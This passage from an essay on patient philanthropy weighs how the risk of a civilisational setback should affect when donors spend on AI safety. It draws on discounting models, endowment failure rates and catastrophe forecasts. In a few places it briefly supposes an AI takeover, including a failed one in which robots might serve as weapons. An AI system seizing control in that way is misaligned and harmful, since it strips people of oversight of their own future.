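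Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, found the same one-for-one effect for human extinction. In their model, each person has a yearly chance of dying and humanity has a yearly chance of going extinct. A selfish person adds the two and discounts the future by the total. As long as births replace deaths, people who value their descendants' lives as much as their own need to count only the chance of extinction, because their descendants would live on after their own deaths but not after extinction.

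Charitable funds are in a similar position. If many funds support the same cause and each has an independent 1% yearly chance of failing, the cause loses about 1% of its money a year while the rest keeps growing. Together, the funds should spend one percentage point less each year than if one disaster could ruin them all (3% instead of 4% at η = 1). A setback could ruin them all, so dividing the money among countries and institutions protects it much less against a setback than against theft or expropriation.

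Households seem to have responded to the threat of nuclear war by saving less. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* used Gallup surveys to compare 20 OECD countries between 1981 and 1984. After allowing for other influences on saving, a 10 percent increase in the fraction of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that individuals who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

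Both results are correlations, and 20 countries is a small sample. The people in these studies were saving mainly for themselves and their families, and many may have expected to die in such a war. A donor who wants to help the survivors has a reason to save that those households lacked, as long as some of her money survives.

### If part of the money survives

Let φ be the fraction of the fund that survives a setback, and h the yearly chance of one. The discount rate δ in Ramsey's rule then becomes

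δ + h(1 − φ^(1−η)).

This assumes that after the setback the donor is still the only funder, earns the same return and can fund the same kinds of projects. The table gives the best yearly spending share, again with a 5% return and a 3% discount rate.

| Curvature η | No risk of a setback | 1% yearly risk of losing everything | 1% yearly risk of losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 1.6% |
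| 1 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

A 1% chance of losing half the fund is a reason to spend sooner at η = 0.5 but a reason to save at η = 2, because η determines how much more good each remaining dollar does after the loss. At η = 2, a dollar does four times as much good when only half the money remains. Half of each saved dollar survives, so a dollar the donor saved does twice as much good after a setback as it would have done without one. At η = 0.5, each remaining dollar does only 1.4 times as much good, which does not make up for losing half of them. At η = 1, the two effects cancel, so the risk does not affect how fast the donor should spend.

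A simpler method is to lower the assumed return by the average yearly loss, which here is half a percentage point. This gets the direction of the effect right but understates its size when the curvature is high. At η = 2, it lowers the spending share from 4% to 3.75%, but the correct share is 3.5%.

Economists who study how households and nations save had already found this reversal. Gourio (2012), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Time-Varying Risk Premia*, began with a simple economy in which disasters strike at random and destroy part of the capital. A disaster could be a war, or people seizing assets and then using them badly. Each year, people decide how much to consume and how much to invest. When a disaster becomes more likely, they invest more if η is above 1, less if it is below 1, and the same amount if it equals 1.

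Gourio also showed that a constant risk of disaster has the same effect on saving as a change in the discount rate, if the disaster reduces capital and productivity by the same proportion. In the simplest version of his model, this change is given by the formula above, written in yearly steps.

The rule is much older. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, traced versions of it to papers published between 1962 and 1971, and proved it for a much wider range of bad news about the future. They stated it in terms of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending between years and equals 1/η in Ramsey's model. Isore and Szczerbowicz noted that Gourio's finding that a greater risk of disaster can set off a recession depends on an elasticity above 1, or η below 1.

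The threat of disaster can lead even a cautious person to save less. In Ramsey's model, η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. Barro (2007), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, separated the two and found that the dislike of uneven spending determines whether disaster risk makes people save more or less. In his main example, people are strongly averse to risk but fairly willing to shift spending between years (equivalent to η = 0.5). Removing all risk of disaster raises their yearly saving from 7.5% to 9.2% of the capital stock, so the risk had been making them save about a fifth less. The size of that effect depends on his assumptions, and Flynn and colleagues report that economists still disagree about whether the true elasticity, which measures willingness to shift spending between years, is above or below 1.

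The relevant curvature (η) is that of the donor's own cause, which in AI safety is probably below 1. Cook and Corlouer assumed 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. Open Philanthropy arrived at about 0.4 for the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. At η = 0.7, a 1% yearly chance of losing half the fund adds only 0.19 points to the discount rate. A 1% chance of losing nine-tenths adds 0.5 points, and a 1% chance of losing everything would add a full point. The risk of a partial loss is therefore a reason to spend sooner, but a fairly weak one.

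### A donor who is one of many

The partial-loss formula gives strange results when η is high and almost nothing survives. At η = 2, if only a tenth of the fund would survive, the formula gives a spending share of −0.5%, so no best plan exists. But if nothing would survive, the total-loss case applies and the donor should spend 4.5% a year.

The advice changes this much because the model leaves out other funders. As the fund shrinks towards zero, so does all spending on the cause, so the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. In reality, other funders would usually have some money left.

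For a donor who provides only a small part of a field's money, what matters is how well her savings survive compared with everyone else's. Let F be the fraction of the field's total funding that survives. A dollar she saved then does

φ/F^η

times as much good if there is a setback as it would have done without one. Suppose η = 0.7, and that half of her money survives but only a tenth of the field's does. The result is 2.5, so the risk of a setback is a reason for her to save. If instead a tenth of her money survives and half of the field's does, the result is 0.16, and the risk is a reason to spend. If she loses everything, the result is zero whatever happens to the others.

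Gourio draws a related distinction. People save more when a danger threatens their future productivity, but may save less when it threatens the return on their savings. The first case applies to a donor whose money would survive while other people's vanished. If only her own fund is in danger, the second case applies, and the model of Flynn and colleagues suggests that she should usually spend sooner even if η is well above 1. A lower return is a reason to spend sooner at any η below 2 when savings make up half of the money available later, and at any η below 100 when they make up a hundredth.

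All of this assumes that the money can still buy something useful. After a setback of a century or more, there might be no AI researchers to hire for generations, however valuable their work would be.

### If the setback destroys the safety work too

Safety research has to last until AGI arrives, and a setback before then could destroy the research as well as the money. Ramsey's rule does not allow for this.

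Suppose a donor can pay for research today or invest the money and buy research shortly before AGI. Let H be the chance of a setback in the meantime. Such a setback would delay humanity's first attempt at AGI, and people could still use whatever research or money survived until then. Let s be the fraction of the research that survives (in Ramsey's rule, s stood for the spending share), and let φ be the fraction of the money. On average, a dollar's worth of research bought today keeps 1 − H + Hs of its value. The saved dollar keeps 1 − H + Hφ, multiplied by its investment growth. Saving therefore does more good if the money grows by more than

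(1 − H + Hs)/(1 − H + Hφ).

If neither the research nor the money survives, this threshold is 1. The risk cancels out, as the risk of extinction by asteroid does, because the setback takes away the same share of both options. The commenter's objection therefore favours spending on research now only if the research would survive a collapse better than the money.

Even then, the effect can be small. If the chance of a setback, H, is 10%, and a setback would destroy all of the money but none of the research, the threshold is 1/0.9, or 1.11. At a 5% return, the fund grows by that factor in about two years. A 10% chance of a setback could represent a hazard of about 0.5% a year over 20 years, and in that time the fund would grow 2.72-fold.

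The effect is larger if safety research becomes more valuable after a setback. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, an extra piece of work is worth more when people have done less work in total. If the survivors' descendants had a fifth as much safety work to draw on, each surviving piece would be worth five times as much. The threshold would then rise to (0.9 + 0.1 × 5)/0.9, or 1.56, and savings growing at 5% a year would take about nine years to reach it.

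Surviving money would also be worth more in that situation, because it could buy scarce research. The table applies the higher value to both, with H at 10%.

| Research that survives | Money that survives | Growth needed if safety work is equally valuable after a setback | Growth needed if it is five times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | None | 1.06 | 1.28 |
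| All | None | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Half | Half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | Half | 0.95 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the money survives a setback better than the research does, so the risk of a setback is a reason to save. With safety work five times as valuable, the donor could lose a fifth of her money on bad investments and still do slightly better than by buying research now. The last row might describe efforts to influence today's AI companies, since influence over a company ends if the company does.

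The likelihood of a setback matters most when research survives and money does not. If H were 30% instead of 10%, the two thresholds in the third row would rise to 1.43 and 3.14. At a 5% return, a fund would take 23 years to reach the higher one. A donor who expects AGI within a decade could not wait that long, but she would also face fewer years of setback risk. If that risk is 0.5% a year, H is 3.4% over seven years, and the thresholds are 1.04 and 1.18. Her fund would grow 1.42-fold in that time, which is above both thresholds.

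These thresholds isolate the effect of a setback. They leave out diminishing returns and the chance that AGI will arrive before the donor has spent her money, either of which could matter much more.

Research bought today and research bought just before AGI would both exist by the time of a setback after AGI, and would be equally exposed to it. MacAskill's Sisyphus risk therefore gives a donor little reason to prefer one over the other, but it does matter for money she plans to keep until after AGI arrives.

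### Money for prevention and money for recovery

A donor might keep money past the arrival of AGI to prevent a setback or to help people rebuild after one. Economists who study insurance make a similar distinction, which *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* takes from 1972 work by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as safer wiring does for a house fire, while self-insurance makes the loss less severe, as a sprinkler system does.

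MacAskill argues for endowments mainly as a way to fund prevention, and that money only has to last until the donor spends it. The commenter's objection therefore does little to weaken his main proposal.

The risk of an early loss raises the investment return that a prevention fund needs, but only slightly. In the earlier example with risks of 10%, saved money had to grow tenfold to match AI safety work today. If there is also a 10% chance of a setback before AGI that would destroy the fund but leave the safety work intact, the fund has to grow by a factor of 10/0.9, or about 11. If the setback would destroy the safety work too, the fund still has to grow only tenfold.

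Once AGI has arrived, a setback could destroy the donor's fund if she waits, but the stronger reason to spend quickly is that her money can't reduce danger that has already passed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a setback, spread evenly over the next 50 years. If she waits ten years before spending, there is only a 2% chance that a setback has destroyed her money, but a fifth of the danger has passed without her doing anything to reduce it.

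The objection applies in full to money saved for recovery. Suppose a donor locks away a dollar for the survivors of a setback that has a 10% chance of happening, and half the money would survive. On average, 5 cents would reach the survivors, so each dollar they receive has to do 20 times as much good as a dollar spent today for the two options to match. If only 1% of the money would survive, it has to do 1,000 times as much. Twenty years of growth at 5% before the setback would lower these figures to about 7 and 370.

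Such numbers are possible. At η = 1, a dollar does 1,000 times as much good when a field has a thousandth of the funding. AI safety now receives about $500 million a year, so the survivors' descendants would have to be spending only about $500,000 a year on it when they began to develop AGI again. A society that had forgotten the dangers of AI might spend less than that. But the money would also have to last through a recovery that could take a century or more. Somebody would have to remember what the money was for, and a court or government would have to recognise the fund's right to it.

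A donor who wants to help with a second attempt can avoid some of these problems by buying things that last. MacAskill suggests printing the most important findings about AI alignment on durable materials and storing copies in several places. He also suggests well-supplied refuges that could preserve skills and knowledge through a catastrophe. She would make these purchases before the setback, so they are a reason to spend some money now, even though the benefit might come centuries later.

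A general endowment is more flexible than a reserve that only survivors can use, such as a refuge or a buried archive. If no setback happens, the donor can still spend the endowment on something else, whereas the refuge or archive has few other uses. The more likely a total loss of financial assets is, the less that flexibility helps the survivors.

### How preventing setbacks protects the fund

Work that makes a setback less likely also protects any money the donor has not yet spent. If a $100 million fund faces a 1% yearly chance of a setback that would destroy it, lowering that chance to 0.9% saves the fund $100,000 a year on average. The donor probably couldn't reduce a worldwide risk by that much for $100,000, so protecting her own fund is only a small side benefit.

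Large donors as a group have a stronger financial reason to reduce the risk of a setback. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic-linked donors hold $400 billion, the same reduction in risk would save them an average of $400 million a year. They could spend up to that amount each year on reducing the risk and still come out ahead financially, before counting any lives saved. But each donor has a reason to let the others pay, because a lower risk protects every fund.

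The benefit to everyone else would be far greater. Barro estimated that society would give up about 24% of its output every year to remove the risk of economic disasters, compared with less than 2% to remove ordinary business cycles. His disasters were falls of at least 15% in income per person, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression, so they were much milder than a setback of 100 years. The estimate falls to about 5% when he assumes that people are much less averse to risk. It counts only lost consumption, not deaths.

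Growiec and Prettner worry that when people accept that extinction is more likely, they become less patient and so have less incentive to invest in avoiding it, which makes extinction more likely still. This applies most strongly to prevention that takes decades to work. A donor who becomes less patient still has reason to pay for measures that reduce the danger right away.

Successful prevention also strengthens the case for saving. In the total-loss case at η = 1, halving the yearly chance of a setback from 1% to 0.5% lowers the best spending share from 4% to 3.5%. Donors who spend on prevention early can make it safer to save the rest of their money.

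## How likely is a setback, and how often do endowments fail?

The preceding examples used a round figure of 1% for the yearly chance of a setback, but most forecasts imply a lower one. A fund that waits is probably in more danger from everyday causes, such as trustees who lose interest in its purpose, than from a setback. Both risks are hard to measure, because old endowments tend to fail in groups and no industrial civilisation has yet fallen back by a century.

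### Dickens's list of risks

In 2020 Dickens estimated how fast a philanthropist should discount the future by listing the ways in which saved money could stop doing good.

| Risk | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001–0.2% |
| Advanced AI makes money useless | 0.001–3% |
| Economic collapse | ? |
| Expropriation (a state or another power seizes the assets) | 0–0.05% |
| An institution fails or drifts from its values | 0.5% |
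| An individual stops giving | 10% |

For an institution, he put the total at 0.5% to 2.3% a year, but the upper estimates in the rows that apply to institutions add up to almost 3.8%. His 2.3% is consistent with an AI risk of 1.78%, which he had taken from older surveys of AI experts, with extinction left out to avoid counting it twice. Either way, most of the upper total comes from AI. The two rows that describe the loss of an endowment alone, expropriation and institutional failure, add up to 0.5% to 0.55%.

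Dickens called these extremely rough guesses. He also left out changes in giving opportunities, which he thought could add or subtract up to 10 percentage points.

### Markets that lost everything

The expropriation rate comes from stock market history. Of 23 countries with records going back to 1900, two took everything from investors: Russia after its 1917 revolution and China in 1949. Two seizures in 23 countries over 118 years is a rate of 0.07% a year.

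Dickens preferred 0.05%, which gives more weight to larger markets. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) reports that Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market value in 1900 and China about 0.3%. Dividing the sum of these shares by 118 years also gives roughly 0.05% a year.

With only two events, the true rate for a typical country could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.27%, even if the events were independent. They may not have been, since both were communist revolutions. The count is also debatable, because Investment Officer, a trade publication, lists a second Russian wipeout in 2022. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.1%.

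Dickens expected less danger in rich countries, since neither Russia nor China was rich at the time. But Russia was the fifth largest market in the world in 1900, so an investor then might not have seen it as marginal. Dickens also suggested doubling the rate to 0.1% to cover seizures aimed at a particular owner, though he suspected this was too high.

A count of total losses leaves out near-total ones. According to Dimson and colleagues, Japanese shares lost 96% of their value after inflation between 1939 and 1948, and German shares lost 88%. If these also count as failures, the rate doubles to 0.15%. Dickens would include partial losses in the investment return instead. That works for a fund spread around the world, but a foundation that held only Japanese shares would have lost nearly all its value.

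A global fund would have come through the same period fairly well. The world index fell by only 12%, because American and British shares made small gains. It lost 31% in the First World War and 54% between 1929 and 1931. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton reported in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that a mixture of 60% shares and 40% bonds has never lost more than half its value since 1900.

Spreading money around the world may protect it less now than it once did. In 1900, Britain had the largest stock market, with 24% of world value, whereas American shares now make up about 62%. A donor who buys a global index fund therefore has most of her money in one country. She may not be able to move it in time, since Dimson and colleagues found no relationship between an index of geopolitical threats and share returns over the following month or year.

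Money that survives a war may also be inaccessible during the war. All 23 markets have closed at some point, mostly in wartime.

These records are little help in estimating how much of a fund would survive a catastrophic setback. Global investors recovered from the world wars because large parts of the world economy kept working. A setback of a century would leave few parts working, so the 12% loss in the Second World War is a poor guide to the losses it would cause.

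### Foundations that fail or drift

The 0.5% figure for institutional failure has an even weaker basis. It comes from what Trammell called a "cursory look" at foundations and similar institutions set up over the past thousand years that were meant to last a long time and had fairly well-defined values. Dickens found some support in researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that a nation also has a 0.5% yearly chance of ceasing to exist. At 0.5% a year, 78% of institutions would last 50 years and 61% would last a century.

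Individuals are much less reliable. By one estimate from surveys of the effective altruism movement, about 60% of people were still involved after four to five years, a loss of roughly 11% a year. Among one person's contacts, 45% remained after five years, a loss of about 15% a year. Some of those counted as having left may have kept giving without answering surveys, and wealthier people seem to drift away less.

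A 10% yearly chance of drift more than cancels a 5% return. After seven years, a dollar that such a donor keeps in her own account is worth 70 cents to the cause on average. If she puts it in an institution with a 0.5% yearly failure rate, it is worth $1.37. For an individual who wants to wait, who holds the money could matter far more than the risk of a setback.

Some funds survive, and so count as successes in a survival rate, but achieve very little. Trustees managed the estate of the American businessman Wellington R. Burt for almost a century, with only minor payments and no scandal or seizure. By one account, it shrank from about $400 million in today's money to about $100 million, a loss of roughly 1.5% a year, while American shares were returning more than 6% a year after inflation.

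### Why counting survivors misleads

One critic of patient philanthropy thinks the historical failure rate is much higher than Trammell's. For thousands of years, people have endowed temples, monasteries and family shrines that they expected to last forever, and nearly all of those endowments are gone. The critic emphasizes waqfs, Islamic charitable trusts that the law required to be permanent.

Trammell replied that these trusts did not fail independently. In his example, each year there is a 0.5% chance of a conquest that destroys every waqf in a region. A single waqf then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had divided a billion dollars among a billion one-dollar waqfs, the same conquest would have destroyed them all. A historian who found no survivors among the billion trusts, and treated their failures as independent, would conclude that each trust's risk of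 failure was at least 2% a year.

The critic answered that real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, so their failures are valid evidence, and that any correlation only makes the estimate less certain. That is true, but the extra uncertainty is very large. Suppose the waqfs were spread over 20 regions, each with an independent 0.5% annual risk of conquest. There would still be an 87% chance that none lasted a thousand years, however many there were in each region. Finding no survivors would therefore be only weak evidence for a 2% annual hazard over a 0.5% one.

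The same problem can make endowments look too safe. Many old gifts to Oxford and Cambridge colleges survive partly because England has had unusually stable institutions and property rights. Because they share this cause, their survival is closer to one success than to hundreds of independent ones. If Trammell's sample included many institutions of this kind, his 0.5% could be too low.

Correlation also limits what a donor gains by spreading her assets. Suppose she divides a fund among ten countries, each with an independent 0.05% yearly chance of seizing its share. Over 50 years she loses 2.5% of the money on average, but the chance of losing all of it is practically zero. If there is also a 0.05% yearly chance of a global collapse that would destroy the whole fund, her chance of losing everything rises to 2.5%, and using a hundred countries would not lower it.

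### The missing figure for economic collapse

Dickens put a question mark beside economic collapse because he had no good estimate for it. For the distant future, he roughly estimated a 10% chance that the world economy would collapse once every 10,000 years on average, perhaps in long cycles of development and ruin. That works out to 10% of 0.01%, or 0.001% a year, which he considered too small to matter.

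That figure is a poor guide to the next few decades. It is an average over many thousands of years, most of which may look nothing like a century with nuclear weapons and rapidly improving AI. It also leaves out the chance that the true rate is higher. If a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that the true hazard is 0.5% a year, that possibility adds 0.005% to the expected annual hazard, five times Dickens's total.

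We cannot tell from recent history how likely a setback is. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without one, but it would have had a 44% chance of doing so even if the risk were 1% a year.

### Forecasts of a catastrophe that people survive

Forecasters usually ask how many people a disaster would kill rather than how much technology it would destroy. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that various dangers would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives their median estimates up to 2100 and the constant yearly hazard each implies.

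| Cause | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Per year | Experts, by 2100 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.05% | 8% | 0.11% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.03% | 12% | 0.16% |
| Any cause | 9% | 0.12% | 20% | 0.29% |

These figures include extinction, which the superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 6%. Excluding extinction, the hazard from all causes is roughly 0.1% a year for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts.

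Even that is probably too high for a setback of 100 years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people without setting the continent's technology back a century. A modern economy depends on more specialists and longer supply chains, so it might be more fragile, but nobody knows by how much. If one in ten of these catastrophes caused a full setback, the yearly hazard would be only 0.01–0.02%.

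Forecasts of nuclear war also vary a lot with the question. In a survey the institute published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.24% a year. Superforecasters gave 1%, or about 0.05% a year. Superforecasters in the tournament had implied the same yearly rate for a catastrophe about 80 times as deadly. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one, so unless the danger grows later in the century, at least one of these figures is wrong.

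The pandemic figures are probably too low now because of AI progress. A natural pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, and in some models a flu that kills a third of humanity occurs only about once in 10,000 years. Someone designing a pathogen could try to get around this limit, and AI can help with the design.

In 2025 the institute asked experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most had expected AI to take years to reach that level, but a model had already done so by the time the results came out. The experts thought that safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

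An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far smaller than a setback. The experts were not forecasting pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, but if the same fivefold increase applied to those, the tournament experts' hazard would rise from 0.04% to about 0.2% a year. The AI figures may also be out of date, because the tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and Todd found that superforecasters were among those who had most underestimated AI progress since.

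Faster progress also leaves less time for a setback before AGI. A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to a 4.9% chance over 25 years. If AI doubled the annual risk but AGI arrived in seven years, the chance of a setback before AGI would be only 2.8%, and more of the danger would come afterward.

### What these hazards do to the case for waiting

The threshold rule shows how much saved money must grow to match research bought now. The table uses the case least favourable to saving, in which a setback destroys all the money but none of the research.

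| Yearly chance of a setback | AGI in 7 years | AGI in 7 years, research worth five times as much after a setback | AGI in 25 years | AGI in 25 years, research worth five times as much after a setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.2% | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.28 | 2.42 |

At a 5% return, money grows 1.42-fold in seven years and 3.49-fold in 25. A 0.55% yearly risk of expropriation or institutional failure lowers expected growth to 1.37-fold and 3.04-fold. This still exceeds every threshold in the table, but barely when AGI is seven years away, the hazard is 1% and research becomes five times as valuable.

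On any of these forecasts, setback risk before AGI is therefore a weak reason to spend early. A setback risk of 0.2% a year raises the 25-year threshold by 5%, while the ordinary risks to an endowment reduce its expected value by 13% over the same period. The chance that AGI arrives before the donor has spent her money matters far more than either, at about 10% a year with a median arrival date seven years away.

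### Would advanced AI make setbacks rarer?

In MacAskill's main example, the chance of a setback after AGI is 10%. Over 50 years, that is 0.21% a year, about the same as the tournament experts' estimate of the annual risk from all survivable catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The chance would reach 10% only if nearly all such catastrophes set technology back by a century, or if the decades after AGI were much more dangerous than today.

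Davidson, a commenter, suspected that 10% was too high. He thought that robots as capable as people would protect civilisation against disease, so a pandemic could cause a setback only if it struck before they arrived.

If he is right, the length of that interval matters a great deal. The hazard would have to be about 1% a year for pandemics to have a 10% chance of causing a setback within ten years, and 2.1% a year for the same chance within five. The experts' figure is only 0.2% a year even after being raised fivefold for AI, so Davidson's doubt about pandemics looks well founded if capable robots follow AGI within a decade.

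But there would have to be enough capable robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories without human help, and to make their own replacements. Until then, a pandemic that killed the remaining human workers could also stop the machines. Another of MacAskill's commenters expected strong defences against pandemics to take a long time even after AGI, which would lengthen this dangerous period.

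Robots offer much less protection against nuclear war, and in a failed AI takeover they might be among the weapons. Another commenter also distinguished between causes, and thought superintelligence would almost certainly solve climate change, but that nuclear weapons might remain a danger if several rival powers had superintelligence.

MacAskill hopes that a single trusted coalition would make such wars less likely. One commenter replied that rulers often treat their people better when they fear foreign rivals, so a world government might face more civil unrest. The commenter also thought that AI systems might have more reason to cooperate with people if they needed allies against other AI systems. Neither offered evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question in advance.

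A rough estimate can combine these points. Take the tournament experts' hazard for nuclear war over 50 years, which gives about 5%, and the fivefold pandemic hazard for the ten years before robots become common, which gives about 2%. The chance of a setback after AGI is then about 7% if every catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity causes one, and 0.7% if only one in ten does. (This leaves out disasters caused by AI, since much of that danger belongs to the first attempt.)

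Whether the chance of a setback is 7% or 0.7% could matter a great deal to a donor who wants to save money for preventing setbacks. If each attempt at AGI carries a 10% risk, and a dollar removes the same fraction of that risk as of the setback risk, her savings must grow about 15-fold to match AI safety work today when the chance of a setback is 7%, and about 158-fold when it is 0.7%. If a dollar instead removes the same number of percentage points from either risk, her savings must grow 10- or 11-fold in both cases, but that assumption is hard to defend for a 0.7% risk, which is less than one point in total.

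## How dangerous would a second attempt be, and what could be left for it?

The earlier calculations gave the second attempt the same risk as the first. With both at 10%, a 10% chance of a setback in between added 0.9 percentage points to the total risk. If the second attempt's risk were 2%, the same chance of a setback would add less than 0.2 points, and if it were 40%, it would add 3.6.

The case for saving changes just as much with the second attempt's risk. Suppose there can be only one setback, and a dollar reduces setback risk by as many percentage points as it reduces AI risk. Money saved to prevent the setback has to grow 55-fold to match safety work today if the second attempt has a 2% risk, 11-fold if it has a 10% risk, and 2.7-fold if it has a 40% risk.

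### Chance and uncertainty

A donor who puts the risk of the first attempt at 10% could mean two things. One commenter on MacAskill's draft illustrated the difference with two coins, one fair and the other with either two heads or two tails, though nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but the other is certain to.

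Alignment may be like the second coin. Enough training data may be all it takes to align an AI, or no amount may be enough. Either way the answer is fixed, so a civilisation that has aligned one superintelligence by this method could expect it to work again.

Most real cases are mixtures. Suppose the donor thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, which averages 10%. Humanity survives 98% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so survival is mild evidence for the lower risk, and her estimate for a second attempt falls to 9.3%. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that failure is certain and a 90% chance that it is impossible, survival rules out certain failure and her estimate falls to zero.

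In general, if her estimates of the true risk have an average of p and a variance of v, survival lowers the average to

p − v/(1 − p).

All four beliefs in the table give the first attempt a 10% risk.

| Belief about the first attempt | Risk of a second attempt | Points added by a 10% chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 10% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Equally likely to be 2% or 18% | 9.3% | 0.84 |
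| 90% likely to be 2%, 10% likely to be 82% | 3.6% | 0.32 |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% | 0 |

A first success greatly lowers the estimated risk of a second attempt when the original estimate included a small credence in near-certain disaster. Uncertainty about whether the risk is somewhat higher or lower has little effect. A donor whose 10% risk estimate mainly reflects the possibility that the most pessimistic researchers are right should therefore expect a second attempt to be much safer. This applies only to setbacks after a success, because a setback before AGI gives no evidence about how hard alignment is.

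MacAskill accepted the point but replied that it also lowers the value of safety work today. If an AI takeover is almost certain whatever anyone does, or almost impossible, research now achieves little either, so a donor comparing research with preventing setbacks should discount both. He added that pandemics seem to depend more on chance than AI takeover does, which makes them relatively more important. Another commenter objected that a world where AI risk is low and nobody can change that risk still matters a great deal, because other catastrophes are then the main threat to its future.

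MacAskill's reply is right about facts that nobody can change. But alignment could have a fixed level of difficulty and research could still decide the outcome, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty. If the first civilisation has done enough work to succeed, a second that has done as much work will also succeed, but one that has done less might not.

Suppose the amount of safety work needed could lie anywhere in a ten-thousand-fold range, with each doubling equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, and the first civilisation has a 90% chance of having done enough. If it succeeds and then collapses, a second civilisation with half as much work to draw on faces an 8% risk. The risk is 28% with a tenth as much work and 56% with a hundredth. In this example, the danger of a second attempt depends almost entirely on how much safety work people keep or repeat.

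Some of the risk would return however much a new civilisation knew. Whether rival governments race each other, or a company ignores its safety team, depends on who is in charge, and a new civilisation would have different people in charge.

### Would the survivors do better or worse?

MacAskill expects a second attempt to be more dangerous than the first. Although he calls it a low bar, he thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, so a civilisation that started again would probably do worse. In his example, the first attempt has a 5% risk, the second has a 20% risk, and there is a 10% chance of a setback between them. The setback then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, or 40% of the original AI risk.

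He suggests that the risk might rise because governments could be worse after a collapse, natural resources could be scarcer, and the survivors might inherit dangerous technologies without the habits that had kept them safe. He also suspects that today's world is unusually liberal and democratic, but says others have challenged him on this and that he doesn't find the case very strong.

One author tried to test the point about democracy by using an AI model to classify 74 major civilisations, and found about four independent origins of democracy, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico. The author called this weak evidence, but expected at least one democracy to emerge if a few dozen independent societies survived. The author also thought that existing democracies would probably come through a nuclear winter better than other states. But one surviving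 democracy would not make the second attempt safer if a dictatorship built AGI first.

The argument that a second attempt would be less risky is mostly that people would learn from the first. It would be obvious from early on that an earlier civilisation had built something like AGI, and one commenter thought this would radically change how governments approached AGI. Another pointed out that survivors could design new institutions after seeing how the old ones failed, without the vested interests that keep bad institutions going.

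MacAskill doubts that memories of disaster help much, because he does not think the 1918 influenza pandemic left the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter replied that the response to Covid-19, including the rapid development of vaccines, was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics.

The lesson people draw would also depend on what caused the setback. A failed AI takeover would give them an obvious reason to fear AI. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, they might instead remember aligned AI as the best thing their ancestors had, and hurry to rebuild it.

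### Recovery and repeated collapse

A second attempt can happen only if civilisation recovers. Luisa Rodriguez studied the worst case short of extinction, in which people lose both industry and farming. In their newsletter *Future Matters*, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised her conclusion as at least a 97% chance of recovery.

Farming should return quickly, she argued, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. As a best guess, she assumed it would take about 10,000 years on average if history ran again. She then estimated that leftover books, tools and knowledge would make this 3 to 90 times faster. This gave a range of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions.

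Rodriguez compared these times with the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The survival record of the whole human genus suggests this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, which leads to the 97%. The record of our own species alone allows a rate as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, and at that rate her lowest estimate was 32%. She published the work as an unfinished draft and warned that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time.

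A civilisation that recovers still has to get through the dangerous period that follows. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argued that this becomes harder each time, because every civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. In the model, the dangerous period begins when people can destroy their own civilisation, as they first could around 1945, and ends when they are able to settle other star systems. If it lasts N years, with a yearly risk r of collapse, the chance of getting through is

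(1 − r)^N.

Scarcer resources slow progress, which makes N larger. The table shows two of Arepo's cases. The row for equally easy progress is not in the essay but uses the same formula.

| Civilisation | 0.1% yearly risk, 120 dangerous years | 0.3% yearly risk, 155 dangerous years |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, with 80 years already behind it | 96% | 80% |
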